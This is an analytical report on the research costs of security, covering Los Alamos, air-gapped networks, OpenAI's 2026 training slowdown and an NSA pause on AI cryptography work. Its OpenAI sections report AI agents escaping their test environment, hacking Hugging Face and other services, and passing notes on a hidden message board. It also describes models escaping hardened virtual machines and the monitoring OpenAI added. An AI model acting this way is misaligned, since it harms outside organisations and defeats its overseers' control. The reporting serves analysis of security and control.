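An air-gapped AI project can bring in published papers within days, whereas German journals took more than a year to reach Harvard in 1917. Because the top 1% of papers mattered so much in that period, the project could keep most of the benefit of outside research by importing a few important papers quickly and the rest later.

The project loses more when its researchers have to share knowledge as well as receive it. A researcher who needs help from an outsider usually has to describe the problem, which may reveal a secret. Joint projects, visiting students and criticism of unfinished work require the same exchange. Jia's study is the best guide to this loss, because American scientists could still read Chinese papers. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in the United States cited Chinese research as often as before, on average, so a drop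 in reading is unlikely to explain much of the fall in output.

Suppose an AI project's researchers became 10% less productive, matching the fall in citations. If labour and computing power count equally, as in the formula used earlier, the project would slow by about 5%. Even a project with a three-month lead could accept that, since the most it could slow was 13% in the case where theft was likely and security always worked.

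The true figure could be higher, because most of the scientists with Chinese colleagues could legally continue working with them, while a hardened project would end nearly all such contact. It could also be lower, because a leading AI company already does most of its work with its own staff and keeps its best methods from outsiders, so it has less outside collaboration to lose.

The 33% loss among American biochemists is a better guide to what could happen when researchers lose access to the best work in their field. In AI, much of that work is unpublished and held inside the leading companies, so strict compartments could cut researchers off from work that colleagues next door can see. By the same formula, a 33% fall in productivity would slow a project by about 18%, which is enough to lose a three-month lead but well below the limit for a 12-month lead.

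Some of these losses also outlast the restrictions. Britta Glennon, one of Flynn's co-authors, told Research & Development World that many studies show losing a collaborator "permanently hurts" a researcher's productivity. A project that imposed strict security for six months might therefore work more slowly for years.

### Costs to the project and costs to everyone else

Economists distinguish between private and social costs. The private cost of secrecy is what the organisation keeping the secret loses. The social cost also includes what everyone else loses because they can't use the secret knowledge. Only the private cost slows a project, so only that cost matters when calculating how much security the project can adopt without losing its lead.

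Gross's patent study found that holders of secret patents kept building on their own inventions, while other inventors lost years of follow-up work. Counting all the missing inventions as the patent holders' losses would therefore greatly exaggerate how much secrecy slowed them. Gross points out that established firms may even gain from secrecy, because it holds back their competitors.

The same could happen in AI. If a company hides a method that makes training 20% cheaper, its rivals have to train without it until they find it themselves. University researchers and smaller companies also have to work without it, and society may get better medicines or safer models later. These delays are good reasons to publish, but they don't shorten the company's lead.

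The tradeoff is different if the aim is to protect America's lead rather than one company's. Several American companies are close to the front, and any of them might make the next important discovery. When one company withholds a method from the others, it slows American research as well as China's. Letting cleared companies share methods with each other could reduce that delay, much as wartime contractors could share secrets with their suppliers. But a spy in any company could then steal methods from all of them.

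Keeping research from outsiders can also hurt the project itself. GCHQ, for example, had no outsiders to check its new code for flaws. AI companies that have stopped publishing already suffer much of this harm, so classified-grade security would add little to it.

Companies bear the loss of income themselves from the start. The firms in Gross's study that lost the most had no government contracts, and wartime secrecy had kept them from selling their inventions. An AI company that stopped selling its best model would be in the same position.

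## Los Alamos's 2004 shutdown and software work on classified networks

Researchers suffer when they lose access to foreign journals and colleagues, but security can also use up a laboratory's own time. In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all work there, and some of it didn't fully resume for ten months. Work on classified computer networks rarely stops like that, but new software reaches them late year after year.

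### The crackdown that began in 1999

Los Alamos relaxed its security after the Cold War. By 1993 it had stopped tracking individual secret documents, according to its later director, Browne (2000), in *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*.

Then the government accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at the laboratory, of passing nuclear secrets to China. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* reports that Lee faced 59 counts of mishandling secrets and spent nine months in solitary confinement, but went free in September 2000 after pleading guilty to one count.

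The crackdown had started by April 1999, when Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended all classified computing at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories for two weeks, according to the Department of Energy. By July, he had ordered two more interruptions for security work and training; Department of Energy (1999) announced the third. The department also wanted thousands of employees to take lie-detector tests. In November, Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals, although Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000) reports that Richardson was willing to consider exceptions.

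Some of the rules affected people with no access to secrets. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* describes Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose research wasn't classified. One of his foreign scientists left, he had to withdraw a job offer to a candidate he had spent almost a year recruiting, and a joint project with Russian scientists stalled indefinitely. UPI (2002) reports that foreign scientists also had to stop unclassified research at Fermilab, a physics laboratory that doesn't work on weapons.

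Recruitment suffered early. In February 1999 the laboratory chose five young scientists, all foreign, for its most coveted fellowships. Three turned it down, and the top two blamed the situation at the laboratory, according to *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999). The sample is tiny, but a laboratory spokesman described the same pattern the following year. He said the number and quality of applicants had held up, but more were refusing offers, and Asians and Asian Americans had almost stopped accepting the best positions.

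In spring 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault at Los Alamos for at least six weeks, then turned up behind a photocopier. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to find out why. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), concluded that the hard-drive incident, another security affair and a recent fire had "devastated morale and productivity". They relied mostly on visits and interviews, so they couldn't say how much output had fallen. One employee claimed that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years, whereas The Christian Science Monitor attributed their departure to better-paid jobs in industry.

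Their account is more useful on how security rules go wrong. The rules changed often, sometimes under political pressure and without anyone consulting the staff. Some employees couldn't run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. One employee told them, "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Fear of prosecution also discouraged people from reporting mistakes, which made the laboratory less secure.

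The laboratories did need better security, since a presidential board had counted more than 25 years of reports on their weaknesses. But much of the crackdown protected nothing. The Commission on Science and Security, led by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, reported in 2002 that the Department of Energy decided what to spend on security without considering what science would lose. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre compared the department's secrets to small islands in an ocean of open science and advised it to guard only the islands. The department began to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics.

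### Ten months to restart a laboratory

On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director stopped all but critical work, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk, and each had to pass a review before restarting.

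| Type of activity | Number | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as office work | 341 | 75% by 31 July, all by 18 August |
| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
| High risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | 21% by 25 October, 78% by 3 February |

The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005. Nine-tenths of the activities had restarted within five weeks, but the rest included the experiments that the weapons programme depended on.

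The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees it, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. They differed mainly in how they counted teams that had resumed only part of their work. GAO gives the example of a team that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work had resumed, the laboratory counted a loss of $6,000 a day, while the NNSA counted the full $10,000 until the last activity restarted.

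The laboratory's figure is too low because it left out most of the administrative costs of supporting the stopped work. Including them would have raised it to about $155 million. The NNSA's figure is too high, as the agency said, because most staff had gone back to at least some of their work. GAO couldn't calculate a better estimate because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time. The laboratory said that recording it would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes.

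Los Alamos spent about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so the two estimates equal roughly three and ten weeks of its spending. If an AI company lost the same share of a year's research, it would fall 22 to 68 days behind. That is roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the 93-day American lead in released models, but spending is only a rough guide to progress. Scientists who couldn't run experiments wrote papers and worked on projects they had put off, so they didn't lose all of that time.

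### How the weapons programme caught up

Delays varied widely between projects. A design review for a refurbished Navy warhead came three months late. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, probably fell a year behind in checking detonators because Los Alamos couldn't send it the parts or the disks containing their history. A trial of equipment for taking apart the plutonium cores of bombs was delayed by up to 18 months. The Air Force couldn't discuss a recalled part with the Los Alamos team that was building its satellite sensors.

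Still, managers told GAO that almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. They caught up by dropping less important tests, considering fewer design options and leaving less time to analyse results. An AI company rushing to catch up might cut safety tests in the same way.

Exemptions also limited the damage. Managers let one shipment of nuclear fuel go to France because they expected that holding it back would cause a delay of several years and cost an extra $1 billion, so this exemption may have saved more than the whole shutdown cost.

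A narrower stoppage cost much less than the Los Alamos shutdown. On 23 July, the Department of Energy ordered all its sites to stop work involving the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and the sites other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million. The comparison isn't exact because those sites didn't have Los Alamos's safety problems to fix, but they could continue their other work.

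Los Alamos could take a year to catch up because its main job was to maintain existing weapons, with deadlines that were often years away. An AI company would have to catch up while its rivals released new models every few months.

### The disks that never existed

The two missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks they expected to make but never made, according to an Energy Department memo quoted in Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*. CBS News reports that the FBI reached the same conclusion. GAO adds that the employees responsible had falsified inventory records to cover up the error.

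Reports that the disks had never existed were already circulating in mid-August 2004, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The shutdown continued for another nine months, partly because reviews had found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, over 400 of which the laboratory had to fix before work could restart. The Energy Department also cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. The department had a reasonable argument for being strict, because a laboratory that can't tell a stolen disk from one that never existed can't be sure when a spy has taken something.

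The laboratory cut its stock of classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 20,000 by March 2005. It kept these in 20 central libraries with specialist staff, and planned to get below 5,000 by moving more data onto its classified network. The changes probably made the data easier to use as well as easier to guard. But the laboratory spent $433 million on the network between 2001 and GAO's later review, and only about a tenth of that went to its core cyber security programme, according to Lobsenz's *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain*.

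The break-even model leaves out research time lost to false security alarms. If a hardened AI project had a 20% chance each year of an alarm that stopped its research for a month, it would lose an average of 0.2 months a year, compared with 1.2 months from a steady 10% slowdown. But a single alarm would still erase a third of a three-month lead. An AI company could reduce the risk by having its servers log every copy of the model weights automatically, instead of relying on an inventory that people fill in by hand.

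### How software crosses an air gap

An isolated network also slows daily work, though less dramatically than a shutdown. An engineer who needs a free code library first has to list its exact version and every other package it relies on, because one missing package means another transfer. Someone then downloads the files on an internet-connected computer, checks the digital signatures that show who made them, and scans them for malicious code. A reviewer may also read the code.

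Someone then burns the files onto a disc that can't be altered and carries it inside. A separate computer there scans the disc again and checks that the files haven't changed on the way. The engineer tries the library on a test system before anyone adds it to the internal collection, where colleagues can install it without repeating the process.

Patches, which repair flaws in existing software, take the same route but are more urgent, because anyone can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Attackers can't reach an air-gapped network over the internet, but an insider could exploit the flaw until the patch arrives. Slow imports can therefore make a network less secure as well as less convenient.

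An AI model is harder to move onto a classified network because of its size. A one-terabyte model would fill more than 200 ordinary DVDs, so it has to be brought in on large drives. The network also needs suitable chips and software to run the model, and that software has its own packages to import. Features that rely on web search won't work.

Some government networks have automated the transfer of software onto classified systems. DISA, the agency that runs much of the US military's computing, used to burn CDs by hand to move software from its unclassified development system to its classified one. It now has approval to use a cross-domain solution, a guarded link that checks files and passes them between networks of different classification. This makes transfers faster, but the classified network no longer has a strict air gap, and the military has to defend that one connection very well.

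### Waiting for permission

Getting permission to use a file on a classified network takes much longer than carrying it there. Before the American military can run a new system, an official has to accept its remaining security risks and grant an authorization to operate (ATO). According to FedTech (2025), developers traditionally also had to submit a new package of security documents for every significant update. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes delays of 12 to 18 months for an ATO.

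In May 2019, the Defense Innovation Board's *Software is Never Done* warned that the military's way of developing software took too long, cost too much and exposed troops to unacceptable risk. In 2022, the Pentagon introduced continuous authorization, in which officials approve a team's way of working and monitor the system, so the team doesn't need a new approval for each update.

The Department of Defense says it has made significant progress since the 2019 study. But *Outpaced*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that reforms have hardly changed the first half of the approval process, which it calls "the most significant time suck for new commercial entrants". One military service can in principle accept another's approval, but CSET finds that this saves less work than intended.

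An air gap causes less delay than these figures suggest, because unclassified military systems also need an ATO. Much of the delay comes from the number of officials who can hold up a decision. Lockheed's secret aircraft programs managed to avoid such overseers. A hardened AI project could avoid most of this delay if one official inside the project could approve software.

### GPT-4's fourteen months

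In May 2024, Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated, top-secret network for American intelligence agencies. It was the first major language model to run completely cut off from the internet, according to a Microsoft executive cited in Fortune (2024). OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, so the agencies waited 14 months.

Microsoft spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa, according to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*. The work must have started about four months before GPT-4's public release. Microsoft wouldn't have to repeat all of it for a second model, so later models should reach classified networks faster, provided they run on the same equipment and officials don't restart their reviews.

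One delay can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Newer models have reached the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. But CSIS doesn't give their arrival dates, which are needed to compare their delay with GPT-4's.

A 14-month delay would do more harm now than it did in 2024. In December 2026, it would leave an agency with a model from October 2025. Amazon's Ergo, which anyone can download, is only about six months behind the best models. The agency would do better to download Ergo and copy it onto its air-gapped network.

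An example with invented figures shows how the delay could slow an AI project. Suppose the newest model doubles researchers' output, while a model from 14 months earlier raises it by 50%. Researchers with the older model would be 25% less productive than their rivals, which is about the largest loss that a three-month lead could offset in the earlier calculation.

### Whether an AI company would escape

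An AI company that trained its best model inside the isolated network wouldn't have to wait to bring it in. Its researchers could even use a better model than the public can, since Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 was about two months ahead of the best one it sold. A leading company would therefore lose little from RAND's ban on outside coding assistants.

Isolation even has an advantage for researchers who use AI, because a model inside the network can work on secrets without sending them to another company. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, warns that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask, and mentions that Samsung's source code leaked through ChatGPT.

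The company would still need permission to use each new model. If each of Anthropic's internal models of 2026 had taken 12 months to approve, the company would have been working with models from 2025. The company would need something like the Pentagon's continuous authorization, with checks that take days. These checks would have to be rigorous, because a model that helps with research can read a lot of secret code and might misuse its access.

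Libraries and patches would still have to come in from outside. The company's model could write a small library, which might be quicker than importing one, but somebody would have to check the code. The model couldn't easily replace the software that chipmakers supply with their chips, which changes often and affects how fast the chips run. It could also review incoming packages, and the company could copy the most popular ones every night instead of waiting for an engineer to ask. But a nightly copy could bring in malicious code before anyone outside had noticed it, so the company might wait a few weeks before copying anything except urgent patches.

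## OpenAI's security measures and its 2026 slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then delayed some of its most advanced training for weeks while it rebuilt its defences. It was responding to a real incident, whereas Los Alamos halted its work over two disks that had never existed. OpenAI had also been restricting its own staff since 2024 to keep out spies, so it has experience of both everyday restrictions and a sudden stop.

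### Tents and shared code

OpenAI sped up its efforts to guard against spies after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put its secret projects into "tents", according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Only people admitted to a tent could see the project's code and data or talk about the work.

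The company also vetted staff more carefully and scanned fingerprints at the doors of sensitive labs. It air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and kept other internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this approval rule as protection for the model weights.

The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Over time the company began giving people access to the specific things they needed, so some of the slowdown probably came from making the first compartments too broad. This is one anonymous account and gives no figure for the slowdown, but it fits RAND's expectation that researchers start to notice the constraints once a company divides its work into compartments.

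One of OpenAI's access restrictions, called a tent, covered the reasoning model o1. Staff could discuss o1 with its team only if they had access themselves. OpenAI released a preview of the model four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it kept its lead despite the restriction.

In November 2026, Reuters described a large gap in these compartments, based on interviews with five people who knew the company's practices (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The five said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, where anyone with access could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models.

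Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a single repository makes it easier to work across a codebase but doesn't isolate projects from each other. Plumb describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got into OpenAI's repository in less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in the company's community forum. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two critical flaws, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the repository through one employee's coding tool. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading any of the code.

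OpenAI therefore had something like RAND's ISL3 for conversations but something closer to ISL1 for much of its code, where one stolen login opens other teams' files. Staff bore some of the burden of compartments without getting the full protection. The five people told Reuters that the repository's size and untidiness may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

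### Staff warnings and a hidden recorder

Some OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. According to AsiaOne, they took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

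The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the July incident, two employees emailed top executives to say OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. Reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than former colleagues' memories of what management cared about.

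These accounts show that OpenAI's leaders expected security to slow their work and often weren't willing to accept the delay. We can't tell from them how long the delay would have been. The extra monitoring that the two employees wanted might have delayed a release by days, and the company later lost weeks.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding it there inside toilet paper. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him for a new AI company. The charge hasn't been proven in court, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters.

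A security clearance would probably have kept this engineer out, since non-citizens can't normally get one. The same rule would exclude many foreign engineers who have done nothing wrong, which is the loss Hendrycks warned about. RAND's ISL4 rules on reporting risky relationships and searching people as they leave address the same danger. They hardly slow experiments, but a spy won't report the relationship.

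OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems and in August reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the work, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would join a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

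### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its training

The July incident began when agents built on two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

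OpenAI describes its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume.

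On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The slowdown therefore had two causes, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

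The best-known part of the slowdown was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The pause was already over when the company announced it, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun.

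Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, told TIME in an interview quoted by Forkast that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI had to stop again in September, when an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake and briefly got limited internet access. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives the date of the restart.

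| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Stopped runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet |
| By 18 August | Finished a two-week pause in reinforcement learning; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September | Halted training and testing of its most capable models again |
| 1 October | Resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models, with no internet access during training |

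The September halt lasted at most 29 days, so the two halts together stopped OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning for up to about six weeks. Work that needed extra safeguards was delayed longer. KSL's report on the October announcement doesn't mention the largest run, so that run's delay could be anything from several weeks to several months.

### What the new safeguards take from research

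OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total in dollars or weeks. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small amount for a company of this size, and the delays and lasting safeguards matter more.

OpenAI did publish one figure for a lasting safeguard, the AI systems that now monitor its advanced models during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. Simple detectors check every piece of text a model produces and send anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

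For a rough estimate of the slowdown, suppose half of the company's research computing runs models that need monitoring. The same research then takes 10% more computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can do about 91% as much research. If labour and computing power count equally, as in the earlier formula, progress slows by about 5%. If all research computing ran models that need monitoring, progress would slow by about 9%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual share, but even 9% is below the 13% limit for a three-month lead in the break-even table.

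False alarms could add to this. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. As a hypothetical example, a training run that stopped twice a week for six hours each time would lose 7% of its time. Still, this disrupts far less work than the Los Alamos approach, because a suspicious event at OpenAI stops one activity instead of the whole organisation.

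Cutting off the internet affects the models more than the researchers. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI adopted the ban after a series of incidents. Engineers now have to build copies or imitations of what a model would find online so that it can learn to search the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". It takes a lot of work at first and some upkeep afterwards, but researchers can still read new papers or email the maintainer of a software library, which the engineer in the SCIF could not do.

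OpenAI used its own strongest models to attack the new barriers. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Using models this way saves human labour, and OpenAI expects them to do most of its security work soon. But on 22 October, after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

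The effect of the August reassignment of engineers on research is harder to estimate. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers, but production engineers mostly keep systems running, and few of them would otherwise have been inventing training methods. If they return to their old jobs once the barriers are built, any slowdown from the reassignment will be temporary.

Safety research may have lost less time than other work, because OpenAI moved its safety and alignment projects to the new environments first. Strict security would probably slow safety research the most, but a company can offset part of that slowdown by moving safety projects first.

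### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI's competitive position hardly changed in the weeks after the announcement. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 9 September, 22 days later. That day, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index. Both models scored 53, six points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable.

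The size of the improvement is less certain than the tie suggests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* summarises Artificial Analysis results in which Astra did about as well as Sol on the general index and clearly improved only as a coding agent. The firm's later page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 57. Scores from different months therefore aren't comparable, so only rankings from the same date are much use.

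Astra is also a poor test of the slowdown, because OpenAI had done most of the work on it beforehand. Its knowledge cutoff is April 2026, so OpenAI had probably collected most of its training text by spring, three months before the agents escaped. By early August, Astra was far enough along to show signs of critical hacking ability. The lost weeks would affect later models more, especially any that depended on the large run OpenAI had put on hold.

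OpenAI's next release was slightly behind. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. On Anthropic's index, the gap was equal to less than four weeks of progress. Two halts totaling up to six weeks could explain a gap of that size, but so could the timing of the two releases or a better idea at Anthropic. Leading models overtake each other every few weeks even when no lab has stopped training.

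Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have released without the slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra might have come out a month earlier, or in the same month with a higher score. Some of the idle chips could run smaller experiments, and researchers who couldn't train the largest model may have learned something useful from them. OpenAI may also have had no real choice. Without the slowdown, an agent could have attacked a hospital or a bank in August and caused a much longer stop, so a fair comparison should include that risk.

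The slowdown also had little effect on the American lead over China, because that lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it. Fable 5.1 scored 53 points, so the top American score in early September would have been the same if OpenAI had kept Astra in-house. A company that slows down alone mainly risks its place among its American competitors. The country falls behind only if that company would have had the best model, or if the others stop too.

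That last possibility wasn't remote. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that in late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. In August, according to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways for companies and countries to agree on how fast to develop AI.

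### Keeping agents in and spies out

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. The delay is the closest thing to a modern test of a security-driven slowdown, but its main aim was to contain AI agents, which requires different measures from stopping spies.

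Some of these measures both protect OpenAI's secrets and help control its models. A thief who takes over a research computer needs a connection to send the weights out, and an AI agent needs one to attack another company. Strong isolation between tasks hinders both, as does removing standing access that nobody needs. If OpenAI already needs these measures to control its models, using them to protect its secrets causes no further slowdown, so part of the slowdown from hardening a project in 2026 would already be in place.

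The rest of classified-grade security restricts people, which the August measures barely did. Researchers didn't have to work in a SCIF, apply for a clearance or stop talking to other teams. An engineer could still carry a hidden recorder into a conference room. The 5 to 9% overhead from monitoring is therefore little help in estimating how much compartments would slow research, and the anonymous complaint from 2025 is still the best evidence on that from inside OpenAI.

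The short duration also limits the evidence. A company can put off experiments for six weeks and catch up later, as the weapons laboratories did after 2004, but if it puts off hiring or contact with other researchers for years, it will lose some of those hires and contacts for good.

### What Anthropic would do alone

In February 2026 Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but treated SL4 as something the industry has to adopt together, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Its researchers can presumably tolerate those safeguards, since the company had stayed among the leaders while working under them.

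OpenAI has behaved in much the same way. It adopted monitoring, isolation and the internet ban on its own, but asked for coordination on the speed of development. Both companies seem willing to adopt measures that use up chips and engineers' time, even if no one else does. They are more reluctant to commit to anything that could hold back their research for long.

Yet Anthropic later slowed down without waiting for its competitors. In November it announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks, which is longer than Fable 5.2's lead of four weeks or less over GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic could absorb some of the delay because its best internal model was about two months ahead of anything it sold, though OpenAI presumably has unreleased models too. If Anthropic is still level with OpenAI in spring, its February argument will look too pessimistic, at least for a delay of six weeks. A permanent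 10% slowdown would take more than a year to add up to the same delay.

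## The NSA's pause on AI cryptography research in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to slow their training in 2026, but the government asked them to stop their cryptography research. By December, three American companies had reportedly paused AI research on breaking codes at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects America's own. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do this work, which would bring a small part of AI research under classified-grade security. Most public information about the pause comes from anonymous sources.

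### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

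The fullest account is a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | The companies began private talks with the government |
| October | Anthropic paused its AI cryptography research |
| November | Google's research came almost to a standstill, and OpenAI restricted its own |
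| 30 November | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards |
| 2 December | The NSA called for a faster move to new encryption |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses |
| 6 December | Reuters reported the rules that the NSA was considering |

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and wanted any such work kept need-to-know.

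VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to the week of the public warning, which doesn't fit a pause at Anthropic that began in October. The NSA may have asked more than once.

Three government offices issued the public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies expected. The offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA didn't name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

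Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. By then bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen sharply. A US official said "the world is not ending", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026).

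### How serious the weaknesses are

Nobody has shown that they can read encrypted messages this way. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048 encryption, which protects websites, banking and email, was not compromised (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). But according to VandeHei, the companies believe they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power.

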